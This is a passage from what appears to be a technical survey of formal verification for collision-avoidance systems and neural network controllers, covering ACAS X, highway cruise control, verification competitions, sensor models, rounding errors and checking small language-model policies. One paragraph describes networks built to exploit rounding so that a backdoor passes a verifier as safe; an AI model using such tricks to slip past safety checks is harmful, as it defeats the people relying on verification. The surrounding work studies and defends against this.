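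Jeannin and colleagues derived such a safe region for every advisory except a new one for encounters with several aircraft. They then proved that no near collision can occur if each advisory is safe when the system issues it, however many times the system changes its advisory. They wrote each region as two formulas and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, which made the safety proof easier. The second is longer but doesn't refer to future moments, so a computer can check it with simple arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) used this pair as an example of how to transfer a safety proof from one formulation to another.

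The theorem assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft never changes its velocity and has no collision avoidance system of its own. It also assumes that the pilot obeys within a set delay, usually five seconds, but allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction at up to a third of gravity until then. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight paths by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That makes the theorem a reasonable minimum standard for ACAS X, but it doesn't cover encounters in which the other pilot also tries to get out of the way. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addressed this restriction by modelling the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

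### Comparing the proof with the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the table's advisory with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory would have been. With a three-second delay for the pilot, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points.

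The other 97.7 per cent include points at which no advisory could be proved safe, so they can't all be counted as safe. The 2.3 per cent also isn't the chance of bad advice in flight, because the grid is finer where encounters are more dangerous, and situations that almost never arise count as much as common ones.

In one alarming counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot did anything, the climbing aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the other. The table's advisory to the climbing aircraft is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off 155 feet above its starting height, and about 20 seconds later the other one passes 67 feet below it. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would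 meet, and the developers began to improve that estimate.

In many other cases the real system would have corrected itself, because it can issue a new advisory every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proved a second theorem, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

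These are more serious, because no later advisory is sure to help. In one case both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft starts 300 feet higher and descends faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest later advisory, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, is too weak to prevent a near collision, but an immediate instruction to climb would have prevented it. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into test encounters for the developers. This is probably the most useful result of the work, although the developers had independently found a similar "do not climb" case by simulation.

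The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, but it covered only the grid points, so it could miss danger between them, as in the example of the cart that jumps over a person. Suppose that at two neighbouring points "climb" scores 10 and 0, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "no advisory" scores 6 at both. The best choice is "climb" at the first point and "descend" at the second. Halfway between them, interpolation gives scores of 5, 5 and 6, so the system issues no advisory. If that is dangerous, checking the two grid points will not reveal it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore called their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground.

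One remedy they discussed with the developers was a runtime monitor that would compare each final advisory with the safe regions and replace an unsafe advisory when a safe one exists. The monitor would check the aircraft's actual position, so it would not matter whether that position lies on the grid.

### Checking a neural network against the envelope

A monitor corrects a controller's mistakes as they happen. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead use its formula to check a neural network before anyone installs it. They search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses an action the monitor would reject. For the simple car, the network must satisfy

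p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

for every position p, where v⁺ is the velocity it chooses. If no state violates this, every decision stays inside the envelope, and the safety proof covers the network for unlimited time. The search needs to consider only one decision at a time, as in ordinary induction. The tool does this partly by computing bounds on the network's outputs.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to small neural networks that other researchers had proposed for vertical collision avoidance. They used one of the safe regions from the ACAS X work and considered only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Each previous advisory had its own network, and of the eight they checked, two were safe and six were unsafe. In one failure, the network reverses an earlier advisory from climb to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The result for the two safe networks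 doesn't cover moments when they issue no advisory.

The largest network Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 artificial neurons. Larger networks take much longer to verify because, in the worst case, the number of pieces to examine doubles with each additional neuron.

### A proof about the highway

Prebet and colleagues used the same method in 2025 on a car that follows another along a single lane. The organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference had set this problem as a challenge and supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env, and neural networks that had learned to drive in it by trial and error. At each decision, a network chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

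The envelope depends on where the two cars would stop. Suppose both are 5 metres long and driving at 20 metres per second. The rear car can always slow by at least 5 metres per second every second, and the front car by at most 8. If they brake at those rates, the rear car stops after 40 metres and the front car after 25. The distance between their front bumpers must therefore be more than 40 − 25 + 5 = 20 metres.

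If the next decision may be a second away, the rear car needs extra room to do anything other than brake. Holding its speed takes it another 20 metres, so it needs a gap of more than 40 metres. If it accelerates by 5 metres per second, it covers 22.5 metres in that second and then needs 62.5 metres to stop from its new speed, so it needs a gap of more than 65 metres. The monitor therefore permits only braking when the gap is between 20 and 40 metres, braking or holding speed between 40 and 65, and any choice above 65.

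Strauss and Mitsch had proved a similar rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole reaction time. In this example, that rule would make the car brake whenever the distance was below 65 metres. The envelope of Prebet and colleagues is less strict because it accounts for the chosen action.

They proved that a car inside this envelope never hits the one ahead, however long the trip and however the front car drives within its limits. The proof holds even if braking strength varies and decisions come at irregular intervals. A matching proof covers a car with another behind it.

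### The brake that could accelerate

The proof covered the written specification, in which "brake" always slows a moving car. When Prebet and colleagues examined the supplied networks by hand, they found that "brake" in the simulator instead lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is driving at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The action for going faster could likewise slow the car down.

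A monitor derived from the specification would have approved "brake" in an emergency without checking whether the car would slow down. The proof was correct, but "brake" referred to different things in the specification and in the simulator's program, which is the kind of mismatch between a model and its subject that Smith described in 1985. Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator's settings so that the actions set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network.

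According to Prebet and colleagues' slides on the study, the new network had two layers of 256 neurons and did not crash in 1,000 simulated runs. The verification tool then found 14,917 counterexample regions for the two-car case in 3.6 hours. Each region is a set of situations in which braking would keep the car safe but the network does something the envelope forbids.

A car in a counterexample region may still avoid a crash, since the front car may not brake or the network may correct itself in time. Prebet and colleagues therefore started simulations from situations in these regions. They found 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

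They also ran 1,000 simulations that began when a crash was still avoidable. The front car braked hard, and the rear car could brake only as hard as its guaranteed minimum. The network crashed in 996 of them. They repeated the runs with two safeguards based on the proof. One, a monitor, replaces a forbidden action with a backup action. The other, a shield, picks the permitted action that the network rates highest.

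| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in normal traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward in normal traffic | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Crashes when the front car brakes hard | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward when the front car brakes hard | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The network learned to maximise a score called the reward. The shield did not lower the reward in normal traffic, but the monitor lowered it slightly by sometimes braking when holding speed would have been safe.

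These results strongly support the envelope, but the proof doesn't fully cover the simulated runs. A shield of this kind normally acts only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations, and Prebet and colleagues relaxed the condition. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside it. The evidence for safety in the simulator itself is 1,000 runs without a crash, which by the 3/n rule limits the crash rate to about 0.3 per cent in similar runs.

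### Why training had hidden the danger

The network had rarely encountered a car that braked hard. In highway-env, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other cars. Traffic researchers developed it to study congestion, and the cars it controls almost never make an emergency stop. A network that learns by trial and error therefore gains little from preparing for one, and keeping a larger distance may reduce its reward.

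Two other features of the simulator made this worse. The network's car always had full braking power in training, although the specification allows weaker brakes. The simulator also seemed to start runs from only a small part of the situations the specification permits. The verifier covered the other situations too, which explains how it could reveal hundreds of crashes in the same traffic where the network had completed 1,000 runs without one.

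Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network to correct these faults. Four fifths of its training runs began in situations where the envelope guaranteed that a crash was avoidable. At each decision, other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop. To make verification easier, the researchers reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons and assumed that the brakes always had the same strength.

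The second network did not crash in 1,000 runs with a front car that braked hard. But when the researchers verified it with two to five cars on the road, the tool found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The network was therefore still unsafe, even though it had been trained on the known danger and had passed 1,000 tests of it. It was not necessarily worse than the first network, because this check included more cars and assumed different brakes.

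Prebet and colleagues concluded that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the model may be wrong, but in this case the written specification supported their model. The study compared the model only with the simulator, so it did not establish how well either one matches real cars.

### Crashes that the time step created

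Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 situations in normal traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed in the simulator even if it braked immediately. The proof guarantees that braking prevents a crash in all of these situations.

The cause was the simulator's time step. The proof treats motion as continuous, whereas highway-env uses Euler's method, which updates positions and speeds in small jumps. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second slows by 5 metres per second every second. In continuous motion, it stops after 40 metres. If a simulator makes ten updates per second and moves the car at its old speed throughout each one, the car stops after 41 metres. With 100 updates per second, it stops after 40.1 metres. The car therefore hits an obstacle 40.5 metres away in the first simulation but not in the second.

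In the example of the cart that jumped over a person, a time step hid a real collision. Here a time step produced false collisions, which Prebet and colleagues call Euler crashes. When they simulated the same situations with smaller steps, the braking car no longer crashed, but the car controlled by the network still crashed in almost all of them.

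## 2017 to 2025: Neural network controllers, sensors and rounding

To find the highway network's mistakes, the verification tool had to determine what the network could output across a whole region of situations. A region contains infinitely many situations, so the network can't be run on each one. Most methods developed since 2017 instead compute an over-approximation of the network's output. Such a proof still depends on the model of the sensor that feeds the network and on how the robot's computer does arithmetic.

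### Bounding a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Verifiers most often deal with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a network receives a cart's distance x to an obstacle, where x is between 4 and 6 cells. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x − 5). Since x − 5 lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. A second neuron computes b = ReLU(5 − x), which also lies between 0 and 1. In the next layer, one neuron computes c = ReLU(a + b) and another computes e = ReLU(a − b). The network's output is c − e.

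| Quantity | Bounds from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| b | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| c | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| e | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output, c − e | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The bounds loosen because the intervals for a and b don't record that both depend on x. The value of a is 1 only when x is 6, and b is 1 only when x is 4, so c can never be 2. Each layer can add more impossible combinations, so in a deep network the final interval may be too wide to prove anything.

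If the output must never exceed 1, the upper bound of 2 causes a false alarm. Splitting the input range at 5 removes it. When x is between 4 and 5, a is 0 and the intervals give an output between 0 and 1. When x is between 5 and 6, b is 0 and they give an output between −1 and 1. The output never exceeds 1 in either half, so the requirement holds. Tools repeat such splits until they prove the requirement, find a violation or run out of time, a method called branch and bound.

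The other remedy is to use a shape that records how each quantity depends on x. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. So a is between (x − 5)/2 and (x − 5)/2 + 1/2, and b is between (5 − x)/2 and (5 − x)/2 + 1/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, and a + b lies between 0 and 1, which is the true range.

Tools use several such shapes:

- **Linear bounds** put a straight line below and above each neuron's output, as in this example.
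- **Zonotopes** describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of error terms that the quantities share.
- **Star sets** add linear constraints on those terms, and can describe the outputs of a ReLU network exactly.
- **Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models** have curved sides, which suit motion that follows curves.

An exact answer is possible because each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which of these each neuron does, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which modified a standard algorithm for linear constraints so that it had to split only some neurons into cases. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 neurons each, built for ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X that gives aircraft turning instructions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural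 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

### What the competitions measure

The competition gives every tool the same networks and properties. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks ranging from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. Each set of related checks could take at most six hours, so the checks in a set of 100 could average at most 3.6 minutes each.

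In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. The network with 138 million parameters classifies photographs, and some of the 18 checks on it test only whether changing a single pixel can change the label. Even for such narrow questions, difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. One of the 2026 organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and 2,994 were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

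Some of the "safe" verdicts in the competition were not proofs. A tool called SobolBox samples inputs and searches near those with the most extreme outputs, so its bounds under-approximate the range of possible outputs. It reports "safe" if those bounds contain no violation, a verdict its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026, SobolBox earned points for 204 such verdicts as if they were proofs. The organisers recorded only two errors, but they usually don't know the right answer in advance and can penalise a false "safe" only if another tool finds a counterexample. To test for false "safe" verdicts, one set of networks contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods.

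### Following the network and the motion together

These checks concern a single decision. As the proofs about cars showed, that is enough if someone has already proved an envelope of safe actions. Without an envelope, the verifier has to follow the network and the motion together, step by step:

1. Start with a shape that covers every possible starting state.
2. Work out what the sensors could report in those states.
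3. Bound the network's output for those reports.
4. Follow the equation of motion until the next decision, covering every instant in between.
5. Check that the result doesn't touch an unsafe state, then continue from the new shape.

The bounds can loosen at every step. Suppose a cart is within 1 metre of the middle of the corridor, and its controller halves the error at each decision. After ten decisions the cart is within a millimetre of the middle. But suppose a verifier bounds the position and the correction separately, with the position between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. By its bounds, the cart may be 1.5 metres off after one decision and 58 metres off after ten. Tools avoid this by expressing the correction as a formula in terms of the position, plus a small error term.

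*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on 12 control problems. Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The table gives the period each proof covers and the time each successful tool took.

| Task | Neurons in the controller | Period covered | Successful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
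| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 layers of 20 | 5 seconds | immrax 0.07 s, JuliaReach 0.6 s, CROWN-Reach 2.5 s, CORA 3.1 s, NNV 27 s |
| Drive a simple vehicle to a target | 1 layer of 500 | 10 seconds | CORA 8 s, CROWN-Reach 10 s, JuliaReach 16 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 seconds | CORA 30 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min |
| Pass an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 seconds | CROWN-Reach 2 min, CORA 7 min |
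| Pass an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 seconds | CORA 2 s, JuliaReach 5 s, CROWN-Reach 21 s, immrax 42 s, NNV 7 min |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | 40 seconds | None |

Training affected verification time more than controller size did. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the ordinary obstacle controller, but only 2 seconds for one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The size of the starting region also mattered. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor safe from the full region, although simulations suggested it was. It succeeded when each starting position and speed could vary by only a hundredth as much.

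In the competition's collision avoidance problem, simplifying the model of the pilot hid an unsafe case. The system is a variant of ACAS X, and the pilot may respond to most of its instructions with any of three accelerations. After an instruction to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. The organisers let tools that couldn't handle every combination use a single acceleration each time, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

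In one scenario, an aircraft about 130 feet above another is descending at 22.5 feet per second. With the middle acceleration, four tools proved that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. With the less favourable one, three of those tools found a violation. The fourth, JuliaReach, had checked only the middle acceleration, so on its own it would have missed the violation. Even the less favourable choice may not be the worst, because it brings the aircraft as close as possible at each step, and another sequence of accelerations could bring them closer later.

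How tools modelled the controller's timing also changed a verdict. Most tools modelled controllers that act at fixed intervals, as the problems specify, but immrax could handle only networks that react continuously. In a pendulum problem, the other four tools proved that the controller brings the angle into the required range within half a second and keeps it there for the next half-second, while immrax found a run that arrives too late. Both results are correct for their own models. The mismatch caused a false alarm here, but modelling a fixed-interval controller as continuous could also hide a failure that happens between two decisions. The fast immrax results in the table are therefore not proofs about the specified controllers.

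### A racing car that steers by laser

The controllers in these problems receive exact positions and speeds, but a robot has to rely on sensors such as LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures how far each one travels before hitting something. The verifier in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) divides a robot's surroundings into regions where the sensor readings follow a simple formula in the robot's position. It requires the sensor to face the same way throughout and assumes that every ray returns the distance to the nearest obstacle.

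In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) let the sensor turn with the vehicle, then tested their proofs on the real vehicle, a small racing car in a square circuit of corridors. The car's throttle was fixed, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and a neural network chose the steering angle ten times a second from LiDAR readings alone.

The car's sensor measures 1,081 rays. The researchers gave their networks only 21, 41 or 61 of these, because each ray makes verification harder. A ray's length is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and a line perpendicular to the wall. If the wall is 1 metre away, turning a ray from 10 to 11 degrees lengthens it by 3 millimetres, but turning it from 75 to 76 degrees lengthens it by 27 centimetres. A small uncertainty about the car's heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in some readings.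 Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to analyse each possibility separately.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks in simulation with the DDPG and TD3 algorithms. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Training rewarded the networks for avoiding crashes and for steering gently on the straights, the latter partly because smooth steering is easier to verify.

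The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor. Verisig had to prove that the car would never come within 30 centimetres of a wall during the next seven seconds, long enough to take one corner and get about halfway down the next corridor. The tool divided the strip into pieces half a centimetre wide and bounded the car's path from each. If the bounds became too loose, the researchers reduced the pieces to 2 millimetres and then to 1.

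Ten of the 12 controllers with 21 rays passed. The slowest proof had 40 pieces, which took an average of 6.4 hours each, or about 255 hours of processor time in total, to cover seven seconds of driving. About a tenth of the total verification time went on the network, and the rest on the motion and the sensor. One controller with 41 rays passed on 98 of its 100 pieces, but the researchers stopped the runs for the other two pieces after 24 hours, so its proof is incomplete. No controller with 61 rays passed.

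They then drove the car with all 12 of the 21-ray controllers in a real corridor of the same dimensions. Each controller made ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Controller | Proved safe in the model | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, first | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
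| DDPG, 64 neurons, second | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, third | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, first | Yes | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, second | Yes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, third | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, first | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, second | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, third | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
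| TD3, 128 neurons, first | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, second | Yes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, third | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The crashes came from lost rays. When a ray strikes a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away instead of returning, and the sensor reports that nothing is there. The model excluded this possibility. It was otherwise accurate, since more than 90 per cent of the rays that did return were within 5 centimetres of its predictions. Covering the surfaces did not eliminate lost rays, so proved controllers still crashed in 10 of their 100 runs with the surfaces covered.

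Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surroundings match the model. The proved controllers did usually drive safely in those conditions, but the results don't show that the proof made a difference. With the surfaces covered, the two unproved controllers were safe in 19 of 20 runs, slightly more often than the proved ones. With the surfaces uncovered, the training algorithm was a better guide to safety than the proof. The six TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and the four proved DDPG controllers in only 14 of 40. The proofs also differed in how much splitting they needed. All six TD3 controllers passed with half-centimetre pieces, but three of the four proved DDPG controllers needed smaller ones, a sign that small changes in their inputs had large effects.

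The researchers reproduced the fault in simulation by deleting five random rays near the corner. Four verified controllers were then safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. On the real car with the surfaces uncovered, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs. The missing behaviour was therefore easy to describe once someone had seen it. A verifier could let any five of the 21 rays disappear, although that alone gives 20,349 combinations at each decision. There was no point in attempting such a proof yet, because these controllers crash when rays disappear and the researchers could not train one that coped.

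### Stand-ins for a camera

The length of a laser ray follows from geometry, but no simple formula gives the image that a camera will take. Checking every possible image doesn't help, because even 8 × 16 pixels, each black or white, can form 2^128 images, most of which look like noise. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a simpler model, and the proof covers only the images that this model represents.

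Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) used a second neural network that generates images in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, steered by a network that takes images from a camera on the wing. The image generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as how much of a painted dash is in view.

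Joining the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs, whose output existing tools can bound. The researchers divided possible positions and headings into cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre line within a few seconds.

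The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all taken along one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The proof therefore does not cover other runways or anything absent from those images, such as a vehicle blocking the view. The images were also coarse. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they were reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey to keep verification manageable. For the same reason, Katz and colleagues replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitated it.

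A generator that produces too little variety can make the proof easier, because the controller has fewer images to handle. One that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of this problem. To guard against it, they calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This check can detect a generator that has failed to learn its training images, but it can't detect whether those images represent the real runway.

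Chiao Hsieh and colleagues (2022) replaced the camera and the network that interprets its images with bounds on their combined error. Suppose a cart's controller is safe as long as the estimated distance to a wall is at most one cell too large. A verifier can prove this without any images by allowing every error up to that limit. The researchers then measured how often the real network stayed within such limits for a car following a lane and a robot driving between rows of crops. The proof doesn't cover images that cause larger errors, but it specifies which errors are dangerous, so engineers know what to look for, and the measurements show how lighting or the road surface affects the result. The measured frequencies don't prove that the network will always stay within the limits, and they apply only to conditions like those in the test images.

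Corina Pasareanu and colleagues (2023), who also studied an aircraft that steers by camera, built measured error rates into the model itself. They counted how often the aircraft's network gave each possible answer for each true position in a set of test images. These frequencies became the probabilities in a Markov chain, from which a model checker can calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model includes large errors, but only as often as they occurred in the test images, so an error that never occurred there has probability zero.

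A model of this kind also treats errors at successive moments as independent once the aircraft's position is known, so the calculated risk can be far too low even if the average error rate is exactly right. If a network misreads one image in 100, the model puts the chance of five misreadings in a row at one in 10 billion. But if low sun causes the first misreading, it will probably cause the next four as well, and the true chance could be close to one in 100.

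Image generators have since become a standard test for verification tools. The 2026 competition included eight networks that generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. The tools had to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. These networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and their images measure up to 64 × 64 pixels. The scale is much larger than in the taxiing study, but each check covers a single picture, not a vehicle's movement over time. The proof is still limited to images that the generator can produce.

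Another set of networks in the competition uses images calculated from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room instead of the generator. The tools check whether a tiny camera movement, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, can change how a network labels an object. A robot covers that distance almost instantly, so a proof about a whole journey would need a huge number of such checks. The scan also records the room at only one time, without people or changes in the light.

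### When the robot's computer rounds

Even with a perfect sensor model, a proof may not hold for the real system, because most verification methods treat the network as a calculation with real numbers, while computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, an input of 1, and −16,777,216, in that order. The exact answer is 1, but the computer gets 0. If the robot brakes when the output is 1 and not when it is 0, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove that the robot brakes in a case where it does not.

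This example uses unusually large numbers, but the problem also affects ordinary networks. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) searched close to the point where a proof would fail and found images that changed a network's answer, even though a supposedly exact verifier had proved that no such images existed. Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks to exploit rounding by using weights of very different sizes. A verifier classified these networks as safe although they contained a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes the network's behaviour. Small random changes to the weights defeated this trick, but its designers expected that others were possible. Rounding is therefore also a security problem, because a supplier could exploit it to get an unsafe network through verification.

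The verifier's arithmetic can also be inexact. Many tools use graphics processors and rounded numbers for speed. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on a normal processor, but its developers don't claim this for graphics processors.

Rounding also made the competition's results ambiguous. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a check's requirements by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample valid only within the tolerance, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample's input has to meet the requirements exactly. If the network's output misses its requirements by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against a tool that reported "safe". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still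 depend on the software that runs the network.

A repair must cover the whole period that the proof covers, because small errors can add up over time, as they did in the Patriot battery's clock. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extended the method that checks a network against an envelope of safe actions in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025). They first ask whether the envelope itself can tolerate errors.

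Their example resembles the simple car on a straight line, but here p is a robot's distance from an obstacle and v is its speed towards it. If the robot can only stop or move forwards, the envelope allows any v ≥ 0 for which p − Tv ≥ 0, where T is again the longest time between decisions. This is safe with exact arithmetic, but rounding or an imprecise motor might increase the speed by up to δ. A robot at the obstacle that chooses v = 0 could then move at speed δ and hit it. Braking earlier only delays the collision, because the robot can creep forwards a little in every period. No real robot could therefore follow the envelope reliably, even though its proof is valid.

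The remedy is to let the robot reverse. It then chooses v so that

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

At the obstacle, this means backing away at a speed of at least δ, which cancels the largest possible error. Teuber and colleagues describe the general question as a game between Demon, who chooses actions to keep the system safe, and Angel, who chooses errors to make it fail. An envelope is robust if Demon can always win, and Teuber and colleagues give a condition for this that a computer can check.

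They then verify the network with the error as an extra input. If f(p) is the speed the network chooses, the tool has to show that

p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0

for every distance p of at least 0 and every error ε between −δ and δ. Finally, another program, Daisy, turns the network into code that uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. It chooses enough digits for each calculation to keep the total rounding error within the limit. The result is a guarantee for unlimited time about the code that runs, instead of an ideal version of it.

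Teuber and colleagues tried this on two versions of adaptive cruise control and on vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. In the cruise control version with continuously adjustable acceleration, the envelope from the earlier method had a correct proof but was not robust, so they had to change it. The collision avoidance envelope tolerated small errors without changes.

The same calculation can allow for inaccurate sensors and motors if the error has a known limit. Daisy can calculate this limit for rounding errors. The limit for the racing car's LiDAR would have to be several metres, because when a ray is lost, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall.

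## 2020 to 2026: Checking a large policy inside a small model of its world

The networks in these proofs were tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of parameters. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the growing complexity that made learned policies useful also limits confidence in them. If the agent's world is small, though, a verifier can check the policy from its action in each reachable state, without analysing the network's internals. A program can find those actions by running the policy.

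### One query per reachable state

The verifier starts with a Markov decision process that describes the agent's surroundings. A program gives the policy the starting state, records the action it picks, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Because the policy has fixed the action in each of these states, the result is a Markov chain, and a model checker can calculate the exact probability of a failure. The careful cart reaches only 37 of the corridor's 400 states, so 37 queries are enough. A network with a trillion parameters would need the same number of queries if it drove the cart in the same way.

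In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied this method to five small language models. For each state, their tool writes a prompt that describes the task and the current situation, and extracts an action from the reply. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of failure. In the three tasks they used, a taxi has to avoid running out of fuel, an agent has to cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes (Frozen Lake), and a trader has to avoid losing all its money and stocks. The agent in Frozen Lake moves in the intended direction only a third of the time.

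The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row is for networks that learned each task by trial and error.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
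| Gemma 3n, E4B version | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading because its policy never reached the goal. The shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells, and Mistral reached only four states. The counts of states and transitions are consistent with an agent that always tries to move up and slides along the top row forever. This policy passed because the property concerned only the water.

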